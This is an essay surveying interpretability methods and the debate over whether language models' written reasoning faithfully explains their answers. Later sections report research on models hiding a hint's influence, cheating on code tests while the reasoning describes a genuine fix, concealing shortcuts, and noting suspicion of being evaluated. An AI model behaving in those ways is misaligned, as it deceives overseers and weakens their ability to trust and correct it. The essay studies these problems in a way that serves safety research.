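$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_p \in \{-10,\dots,10\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Bigl(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\Bigr) + \lambda \sum_j 1_{[b_j \neq 0]} .$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if fact $j$ is true of person $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if police arrested that person again and −1 if they didn't. The first term is large when the points predict badly. The second adds $\lambda$ for every fact that gets any points, so including a fact is worthwhile only if it lowers the first term by more than $\lambda$. Using whole numbers for the points makes the list easy to use, but it also makes the best list hard to find. With 20 candidate facts, there are $21^{20}$, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$, ways to assign the points. RiskSLIM can still find the best list, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of facts.

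Additive models replace the points with curves. The score is

$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $\beta_0$ is a starting value, each $f_i$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of features that matter in combination. *DNAMite* (2024), which uses additive models to predict how long patients survive, calls a model a glass box if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. Additive models qualify, because a reader can look up each person's age on one graph and their blood pressure on another, and add the results.

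Even here, the explanation depends on a convention for dividing the score among the terms. One way to write the lender's score is $f_1 = i$ for income, $f_2 = 3p$ for the postcode, and no pair term. Another is $f_1 = 0$, $f_2 = 3p$, and a pair term equal to $i$. Every applicant gets the same score either way, but in the second version the income curve is flat, and a reader might conclude that income doesn't matter. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes the remedy, purification, which ensures that each single-feature curve contains the whole effect of that feature alone.

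Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another also leaves the total unchanged, so designers centre each curve on an average of zero, as *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) explains. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the lender's starting value becomes 2, and the refused applicant gets −0.5 for income and −1.5 for the postcode. These two numbers are terms in the additive model's sum, whereas SHAP had to run the model on other combinations of features to get them.

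### Named concepts inside a network

Scoring systems and additive models work when each input already means something, like an age or an income, but a single pixel has no such meaning. For images, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues divided the network in two in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part, $g$, turns an image $x$ into scores for concepts that people have chosen. The other, $f$, predicts the answer from those scores alone, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. To predict the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3, they used ten concepts that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space.

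Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the answer. One version trains both parts together by minimising

$$\sum_i \Bigl[ L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\bigr) \Bigr].$$

The loss $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

Since the image affects the answer only through the concepts, people can correct the model by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is just a flaw in the image, they can change that score and run $f$ again. Koh and colleagues simulated this, using the dataset's labels as the corrections. The typical error in the grade was a little over 0.4, and correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced it to about 0.3.

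Corrections stop working when the concept scores no longer measure the concepts they are named after. In a model trained with very little weight on the concepts ($\lambda = 0.01$), inserting the true values made the grades slightly worse. Margeloiu (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that concept scores could correspond to nothing meaningful in the image.

Koh and colleagues also tried the post-hoc alternative, training an ordinary network to grade the X-rays and then using linear probes to look for the ten concepts in its activations. The probes had an average error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck. On photographs of birds, the probes got 9% of attributes such as wing colour wrong, and the bottleneck got 3%. This fits the Guide Labs argument, since the ordinary network wasn't trained to represent those concepts and they were harder to find there,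 at least with a linear probe.

A bottleneck may also make a network less likely to learn shortcuts. Koh and colleagues gave each species of bird its own kind of background in the training pictures, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the networks with bottlenecks misidentified 48% to 50%. A concept such as black wings applies to many species, and so appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor guide to it. But the bottleneck networks misidentified only 20% to 24% of the birds in the unaltered photographs, which suggests that they also relied on the background, though less than the ordinary network did.

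### Showing the evidence

Other designs point to evidence instead of naming concepts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It divides a photograph of a bird into a 7-by-7 grid and computes a list of numbers, $z$, for each patch. It also stores ten prototypes for each species. Training first lets each prototype $p$ take whatever values work best, then replaces it with the nearest patch from a real photograph of the same species, so there is always a picture to show the user. To classify a new photograph, the network finds the closest patch to each prototype and gives the match a score of

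$$\max_{z} \; \log \frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score is high when the two are almost identical and falls towards zero as they grow apart.

The network scores how closely parts of a photograph match prototypical parts of each species, then chooses the species using a weighted sum of these scores. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a prototypical head and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing. If both have a weight of 1, they add 10.891 to the total for that species. The user can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted, but not which similarities produced the match. These may differ from the ones a person would notice.

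*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) proposed a text model that shows the words it used. One network selects a few words and another predicts the answer from those words alone. Training penalises wrong answers and long or scattered selections. But each word is either selected or not, so small adjustments to the selecting network don't have smooth effects, and the results varied a lot from run to run.

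Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, made this easier by training the parts separately. They trained an ordinary classifier, scored each word with a post-hoc method, kept the highest-scoring 10% to 30% of the text, and trained a new classifier on these excerpts. The scores could be wrong about the original classifier without causing a problem, because the new one sees only the excerpts. With 30% of each film review, the new classifier scored 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.95 for one that read the whole review. It did less well on single sentences from reviews, scoring 0.81 with a fifth of the words, compared with 0.90 for one that read all of them.

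Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the excerpt doesn't show why the selector chose those words or how the classifier used them. For example, a selector that has read the whole review could in principle respond to a damning last line by passing on only a mild complaint from the opening. The prediction would then depend on a line that isn't in the explanation.

### Making missing words familiar

Tests that hide words are hard to interpret because most models have rarely seen text with gaps. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) dealt with this by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text, on text with gaps. They left half the examples in each batch intact. In each of the others, they replaced a randomly chosen percentage of the words, from 0 to 100, with a mask symbol.

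Across 16 datasets, the training didn't reduce the model's performance on intact text. With every word masked, an ordinarily trained model did worse than always guessing the most common answer. The new model roughly matched that guess, which is about the best possible result without any words to read.

This made it possible to test explanations on the model itself, without training a replacement as Hooker and colleagues had to. The researchers masked the words that an explanation ranked highest, a few at a time, updated the ranking after each step, and compared the damage with that from masking random words. On sentences labelled positive or negative, where random choice would score 0, a method that searches for the most damaging order of words scored 56. It was bound to do well, since it optimises the quantity that the test measures. Masking each word separately to see its effect scored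 52, and one version of integrated gradients scored 32. Multiplying the gradient by the input scored −4, no better than chance even on this model.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar call their model "faithfulness measurable" because it has a built-in way to check explanations. A separate method still has to produce the explanations.

### Splitting one output into parts

Guide Labs combined masked training with a concept layer in a language model called Steerling-8B. To fill a gap in a text, the model computes a score $\ell_y$ for every possible word $y$. Each named concept $c$ has an activation $k_c$ between 0 and 1 and a vector $K_c$, and each word has a vector $W_y$. The last step of the computation is linear, so the score splits exactly:

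$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y), \qquad \phi_c(y) = k_c\, K_c^{\top} W_y .$$

The sum runs over the named concepts, and $\rho(y)$ is the residual, the part of the score that belongs to none of them. Here is an invented example for the word "goal" in the sentence "The striker scored a late goal".

| Part of the score | Activation | Effect on "goal" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
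| football | 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| formal tone | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| residual | | | 1.5 |
| total | | | 5.0 |

According to this split, switching off "football" should lower the score by 4. If someone sets that activation to zero, leaves everything else unchanged and repeats the last step, the score does fall from 5 to exactly 1.

Everything else needs to stay unchanged when a concept is switched off. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting all the concepts from the network's activations, so if someone recalculated it after switching off "football", its contribution would grow by 4 and the score would still be 5. Because the residual is defined this way, an exact split is easy to get. Anyone could subtract arbitrary vectors from an ordinary network's activations and call the rest a residual, and the parts would still add up exactly. The split is informative only if the concepts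 account for much of the score and their names are right.

Guide Labs therefore add other losses to the usual word-prediction loss. One compares the concept activations with passage labels drawn from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Another trains a large set of unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and a third discourages the two sets from carrying the same information. They also drop parts of the leftover at random during training so the model can't depend on it.

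Guide Labs' measure of how much the concepts contribute includes the unnamed ones. Suppose that 1.2 of the residual in the example comes from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from nothing identifiable. The measure would then be 4.7 out of 5, or 94%, while the named concepts contribute 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who wants an explanation in words.

### Five conditions

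Guide Labs defines an inherently interpretable model by five conditions: nativeness, agreement, validity, interpretation and coverage. Its definition of faithfulness requires two of these, agreement and validity. The first three conditions concern whether the explanation is right about what produced the output. The last two concern whether a person who reads the explanation will learn something true and substantial.

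| Condition | What it requires | A failure it should rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | Whatever the explanation cites helps compute the output | A probe detects gender in a network that doesn't use it |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, within a stated tolerance | A gradient is right about tiny changes but wrong about removing a word |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for that kind of intervention | A heatmap's score depends on how a network reacts to grey holes in a photograph |
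| Interpretation | The description in words is accurate | A plausible label describes only part of what a pattern of activations represents |
| Coverage | The cited factors account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation gives the size of the rest | A true but minor factor passes for the whole reason |

The categories overlap. Guide Labs also count the probe as a failure of agreement, since it suggests that gender affects the output when it doesn't.

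An explanation can correctly identify a concept that affects a model's output but mislead readers about what the concept means. Guide Labs imagine a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. An explanation that uses this concept may correctly predict what happens when someone turns it down, but a reader will think that only sports has changed. The lender's letter has the opposite fault, because "income" means only income, but raising it doesn't change the decision.

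Each condition depends on some part of the training. The concept layer makes it possible to calculate the contributions, and masked training ensures that hiding a word doesn't create an input unlike those the model was trained on. The labels give the concepts their meanings, and the extra losses stop the residual from dominating. The design alone guarantees only that the concepts are part of the computation and that the final sum is exact, so researchers have to measure the rest.

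The validity of Guide Labs' method for finding the influential words in a prompt is also less certain than it looks. The method uses integrated gradients, with the mask symbol as the baseline. The model was trained on masks and words but not on the blends between them, although Guide Labs describe the path from mask to word as made up of states the model was trained on.

Even if a model meets all five conditions, the guarantee covers only specified questions, not the whole network. A model is inherently interpretable with respect to one kind of explanation, a set of interventions, a tolerance and a required share of the output. Guide Labs say they don't claim to explain every neuron. They can therefore count the masked RoBERTa as inherently interpretable for questions about missing words, although Madsen, who worked on both papers, had earlier called it only "indirectly" inherently interpretable.

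In the striker example, the guarantee covers how much "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the network detected that the sentence was about football. That happens before the concept layer, which contains only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Similarly, a concept bottleneck can show that a bone spur raised the arthritis grade, but not how the network inferred a bone spur from the pixels. Scoring systems and additive models have no such hidden stage, but they need inputs that people already understand.

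## The case for training language models to account for themselves

Building explanations into a model usually means designing and training a new one. Many people already use language models that give written explanations of their answers, and some researchers would rather make those explanations accurate. They keep the ordinary architecture, but either train the model to describe itself accurately or set up its work so that the answer has to come from what it writes.

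Supporters of training language models to explain themselves make two main arguments. One is that on hard tasks a model needs its written reasoning as working memory, so the text must contain real information about how the model reached its answer. The other is that even models without special training already explain themselves in ways that help others predict what they will do.

### Reasoning as working memory

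A language model writes one token at a time, and its network has a fixed number of layers to compute each token. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than the layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back later, so it can't hide this reasoning and still use it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) recounts an argument by Emmons and colleagues from the same year that this limit makes written reasoning a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks.

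*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that written reasoning can serve as memory for any running value that the model can name and find again in the text, such as its current position in a chain of pointers. It was less reliable for counting a long row of identical items, where turning reasoning on helped some models a lot and hurt others.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the argument by giving models maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out. One was an email exchange containing a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, and the answer to the maths problem was the brainteaser's solution plus 4. METR also asked the models to decode each clue without writing anything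 first, to find out which clues required written reasoning.

In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. When the clue was simple, models often did not mention it.

METR counted reasoning as faithful if it contained every major step, even if it misstated where those steps came from. In one invented example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. A reader could reconstruct the calculation from this, but would be wrong about its source. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that leaving out a hint doesn't by itself make the reasoning unfaithful. But the omitted factor may be exactly what someone refused a loan wants to know. METR also warns that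 models may not need written reasoning for simple misbehaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV. The lender's two-factor rule would be even easier to apply without written reasoning.

Even when a model needs its reasoning, individual sentences may not affect its answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. On school maths problems, it changed 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% for two versions of DeepSeek-R1, but only 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These problems are easy for recent models, so the low figures don't refute a claim about hard tasks.

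Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting a sentence from that reasoning changed its answer only 1% of the time. Other sentences may have repeated the deleted information, or the model may have worked it out again. Either way, the model needed written reasoning to solve most of the problems, but a reader couldn't assume that any particular sentence was a reason for the answer.

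The high figures for o4-mini need some caution too. Basu and Chakraborty showed models a single sentence of their own reasoning about whether a film review was positive or negative. o4-mini gave its original answer again only 2% of the time, although guessing should match it about half the time. The damaged reasoning may often have left o4-mini without a usable answer, which would also inflate the number of answers that changed.

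The argument from working memory could also stop applying, because as models improve, they can do more without writing anything down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* adds that developers could switch to designs that reason in activations instead of words, or change the training rewards in ways that make the written reasoning less informative.

### Making the answer depend on the text

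Another approach is to force the answer to come from the written reasoning. In 2023, a model's answer could fail to follow from its ordinary written reasoning. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model is asked how many Lego sets a boy has left after selling some. The model's reasoning adds up his money to $200, but its answer is "0", a number that the reasoning never mentions.

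Their solution was to have the language model write a program and let ordinary software run it. For "there are 3 cars in the parking lot and 2 more cars arrive", the model writes a program that stores 3 and 2 under suitable names and adds them. Comments in the program show which words in the question each number came from. A Python interpreter then produces the answer, 5. With Codex, an OpenAI model, this method was more accurate than ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten sets of problems.

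The program faithfully explains the last stage, because running it produces the answer. But the language model first has to translate the question into a program, and Lyu and colleagues don't claim that this stage is interpretable. A model swayed by a hint could write a program that leads to the hinted answer, and nothing in the program would reveal the hint. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses the same idea for logic puzzles, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a syntax error can also stop the solver.

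A newer method keeps the reasoning in ordinary language and changes how the model learns from it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes training that is meant to make information from the prompt reach the answer only through the reasoning. The model attempts problems and earns rewards as usual, but the training algorithm adjusts the network differently. In one version, the part of the computation that produces the answer has no access to the prompt during this adjustment, so the model has to learn to answer from its reasoning. Another version leaves the computation unchanged but stops the adjustment from strengthening the direct connection between prompt and answer.

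One task Jia and colleagues used was repairing faulty code, where a model can cheat by writing a table of the expected test results while its reasoning describes a genuine repair. They report that their methods made such cheating more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints. Models still have access to the prompt during use, so the methods discourage the shortcut but don't prevent it.

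### Testing an explanation by prediction

The second argument depends on measuring how much an explanation helps. Counterfactual simulation does this by showing a reader a model's answer to one question and having the reader predict its answer to a slightly different one. A faithful explanation should help the reader predict correctly.

Mayne and colleagues score explanations by the share of the reader's errors that they remove:

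$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and the two $A$s are the reader's accuracy with and without the explanation. A score of 1 means that the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it lowers the reader's accuracy.

To score the lender's letter, suppose a reader knows that the lender refused someone with a low income outside the favoured postcode, and must predict the decisions for the other three kinds of applicant. Without an explanation, the reader might expect an approval only if both facts improve, which is right in two cases out of three. A reader who believes the letter's reason, "income too low", will expect the lender to approve everyone with a high income and refuse everyone else, which is right in only one case. The letter's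 score is therefore $(\tfrac13 - \tfrac23)/(1 - \tfrac23) = -1$. A letter that gave the postcode as the reason would lead the reader to predict all three decisions correctly, and would score 1.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave, and collected 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Five language models acted as readers. Every tested model's explanations improved the readers' accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, giving scores between 11% and 37%.

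Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so no explanation could have earned a perfect score. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question would score only 78%. The model's explanations scored 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

About 15% of the smallest Qwen model's explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the question was whether someone earned over $50,000, explanations were more likely to mislead if the second person had a different education or occupation, but a change of race, sex or age made no difference. Hidden prejudice therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause. The explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average score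 was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

Any sensible explanation might help a reader, even if it didn't come from the model that made the decision. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes scored between 28% and 33%, only 2 to 4 percentage points lower than the originals. The difference was consistent across all five model families, so a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about itself that another model's don't. But most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have supplied.

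Counterfactual simulation also misses some false explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one is false, but it would help a reader predict the model's other sums, because the schoolbook method gives the same answers as the method the model used. The score is also an average, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the explanation of any particular decision is correct.

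### Rewarding explanations that predict

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses this test to train models. The main version of the method works as follows.

1. Take a question with two possible answers and add a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them. Run the model with and without the cue.
2. Show a second model, the simulator, the first model's reasoning and answer with the cue. Ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
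3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to be open about the cue's influence. Allow up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
4. Train the first model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Repeat for up to six rounds.

The training discourages the model from misleading the simulator about cues, but not from following them. For example, a user asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut when their husband was saving it, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, but justified "no" by calling the act a minor rudeness and didn't admit that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that the answer would normally be "yes", wrote "I will adjust my response to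 align with your perspective", and answered "no".

A model could do well on this test by saying that every cue influenced it, so Hase and Potts also counted false alarms. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. A score that combines detections and false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. Training also worked much better than prompting. For Qwen3-235B, training scored 25 points higher than the best of several prompts, even though one prompt described the test in full.

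Training helped much less when the questions were changed in ways other than adding or removing a cue. When a language model wrote the altered questions, for instance by asking for the least instead of the most, training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. In two of four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning.

Training on cues didn't improve results on these other questions, and training on these questions didn't improve results on cues. Training on cues did carry over to new cues that favoured an answer, but much less to cues against one. In Hase and Potts's tests, the combined score rose only from 53% to 57% for cues against an answer, such as a fake programmer's comment calling an option incorrect, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour. The models had learnt to report a particular kind of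 influence, which is useful if a developer knows what to look for, but they hadn't learnt to explain themselves in general.

### Learning to describe the network

The simulator has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) instead trains models to answer questions about experiments on their own networks. In one experiment, the researchers give a model the text "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model has to predict whether its answer will change, and to what. In another, it has to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the researchers removed a hint.

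The table shows how often different models exactly predicted the results for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B is a model of similar size from another company.

| Model making the prediction | Swapped activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted in only 9% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer about half the time. The large gains from training suggest that poor self-reports aren't a fixed limit of these models. The lead over Llama also suggests that a model has some advantage in learning about itself.

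That advantage may come from similarity between the explaining model and the model it explains. In a third task, models had to describe what a pattern of activations in Llama-3.1-8B responds to. A trained copy of that model scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, but the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77. A Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers converted the activations into input for it. Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains another better when their activations are alike.

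These experiments fall short of producing a model that explains itself. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the original model and left the original unchanged, so the copy describes the network as it was before training. The descriptions of activation patterns also came from an existing post-hoc method and contained errors, which a model could learn to repeat. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must always check self-descriptions with more rigorous methods.

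OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) describes a different kind of self-report. The researchers ask the model for a separate confession about whether it misbehaved, and reward it for confessing honestly. The reward for the original answer doesn't depend on the confession, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it. By contrast, penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can teach it to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

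### Whether the gains carry over

One objection to all these methods is that a model trained to do well on one test of faithfulness may learn only to pass that test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with six measures in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

| Measure | What the researchers do | Sign of faithful reasoning |
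|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off before it reaches an answer | The answer changes |
| Added mistake | Insert an error and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Unlearning | Alter the network to remove the knowledge behind a step | The answer changes |
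| Matching attributions | Score how much each input word contributes to the reasoning and to the answer | The two sets of scores match |

The researchers used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about science and logic. For each question, a model wrote several versions of its reasoning, and the researchers scored each version on one measure. They then trained the model to imitate the best version, or to prefer it to the worst, and tested the trained model on the other measures. They didn't train on matching attributions, because that takes too much computation.

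Training on one measure usually improved scores on the others too. Training on one of the first four measures, which all involve altering the text, improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning measure improved the other scores in 47 of 55. The results were less consistent among the four text measures, where training on one improved another in 96 of 144 cases, or two-thirds. About half would improve by chance if training had no effect.

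The improvements also varied in size. On the science questions, training directly on unlearning raised that score by about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on filler raised it by 0.04, and training on added mistakes by only 0.01.

Some measures may conflict. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model scores better on paraphrasing when its answer stays the same after the text changes, but better on the other text measures when its answer changes. The conflict was clearer when models trained on different measures were combined. For Llama-3.1-8B, combining early answering and filler raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38, compared with 0.15 from training on early answering alone, but made the paraphrasing score worse.

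Different measures can also rank untrained models differently. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89% of the time and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54% of the time. But the DeepSeek model scored higher on a measure of how much each model's answer depended on being able to see its reasoning.

The objection is therefore partly right. Training on one measure often helps on others, but not reliably enough for a developer to report only the measure used in training. Sun and colleagues found that unlearning was the safest single measure to train on, although their method for it doesn't work well on maths or code, where removing a number or an operator from the network would disrupt many unrelated calculations. They also don't claim that any of the six measures is valid, because nobody has a true account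 of these models' reasoning to check the measures against. A model could improve on all six and still give a false reason for its answer.

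## The case for testing decisions instead of explanations

Some researchers would rather not make safety depend on explanations. They would test a system on many cases with known answers, count its mistakes, check whether it makes more of them for some groups of people, and use it only if the results are good enough. If nobody relies on the explanation, a false one does much less damage.

### Treating a model like a drug

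Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made this argument for medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They thought current explanation methods failed in too many ways to support decisions about individual patients, although people often say explanations will help hospital staff trust a model and see how it reaches its decisions. They recommended rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations, and warned against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

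Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the place that supplied its training data, while external validation uses cases from elsewhere. External validation matters because a model can learn something peculiar to one hospital. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) mentions models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that detected patterns in a hospital's workflow instead of signs of disease. A model like that could pass a test in its own hospital and fail in one that works differently.

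The 2026 paper, which has nearly 50 authors including Ghassemi, compares AI models with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). Doctors have used the drug safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical testing showed that it was effective. Afroogh and colleagues therefore separate the practical question of whether people can rely on a model's outputs from the scientific question of how the model produces them. To answer the practical question, they want standard tests in each field, expert panels to review the results, certificates that record how well a system performed and under what conditions, and audits once it is in use. Patients could then rely on a certified system through a doctor they already trust, as they do with prescriptions. Research on how models work internally would continue, but nobody would present its results to patients as the reasons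 for a diagnosis.

A hospital could instead keep the explanations and ask experts to check them. Afroogh and colleagues argue that this would produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". A radiologist can judge whether an explanation makes medical sense, but not whether it describes what the model did. That is a good reason not to rely on expert opinion alone, but a weaker objection to testing an explanation by changing the input and rerunning the model, as FAX does with its game-playing programs.

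Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explaining one model with a simpler one is self-defeating. As Rudin pointed out, a simple model that matched the original completely could replace it. If the two don't match, they say, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on. But a lender doesn't need the third model, because it can measure how often a simple rule mispredicts its model's decisions without explaining every mismatch. The argument also applies only to post-hoc explanations, not to models that people can read in full.

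### Reasons the system might have had

Outcome testing also appeals to people who think post-hoc explanations give a false sense of understanding. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that many AI-based medical devices cleared in the United States use black-box models. Requiring explanations for these devices would in practice mean adding post-hoc ones, while the black box still made the decisions. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call the result "ersatz understanding" because people wrongly think they understand the model better.

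Two of the same authors, Babic and Cohen, developed the argument in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), which Nicholson Price reviewed in 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. They imagine a law school that uses a complicated model for admissions and a simpler algorithm to explain each decision. The simpler algorithm gives a possible reason for the model's decision, but not necessarily the actual one. Babic and Cohen call such reasons "insincere" and describe three kinds of harm.

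The lender's letter is an example of all three. Someone who reads "income too low" may work for a raise, apply again and get another refusal, because they can't learn from the explanation what to change. If they compare letters with a well-paid neighbour who was also refused, they will both lose trust in the lender. And a regulator that reads the letters won't learn about the postcode, so it can't judge whether the rule is acceptable.

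Babic and Cohen think outcome tests are not enough where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, because people need to know the real reasons for a decision. In those cases, they think the decision should come from a model simple enough to read. They cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as an example of this approach. In other areas, including much of medicine, they would consider accepting a model that nobody understands if it performs better.

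### What outcome tests miss

An outcome test can only find failures that occur in the test. The two lenders whose formulas differed only for high earners outside the favoured postcode would get the same score on any test made from past cases. Anyone who could read the formulas would see the difference. Lenders' records are also incomplete, because lenders don't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

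Large tests can also miss rare failures. If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% only when $p$ is greater than about $3/n$. A system that passes 3,000 tests could therefore plausibly fail once in 2,000 cases, or 500 times in a million uses. This calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safety testing of one of the company's most capable models, acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

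Testing a language model differs from testing a drug because the model may recognise the test. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, describes an OpenAI study from November in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figures were 4.6% to 23.5%. Writing down a suspicion doesn't show that a model behaved differently because of it, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. The researchers learnt of these suspicions by reading what the models wrote, so a tester who recorded only outcomes would have missed them.

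Outcome testing also doesn't settle what someone is owed after an important decision. A prisoner refused parole may accept that the model is right 95% of the time and still want to know whether their own case depended on a clerical error. They can't learn that from an average. Supporters of outcome testing can agree with Babic and Cohen that such decisions need readable models, but they then have to specify which decisions qualify.

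### Whether clinicians notice bad reasons

Even if many explanations were wrong, they would be a useful safeguard if readers could spot the bad ones. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For six of the patients, the clinicians also saw a model's predictions. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

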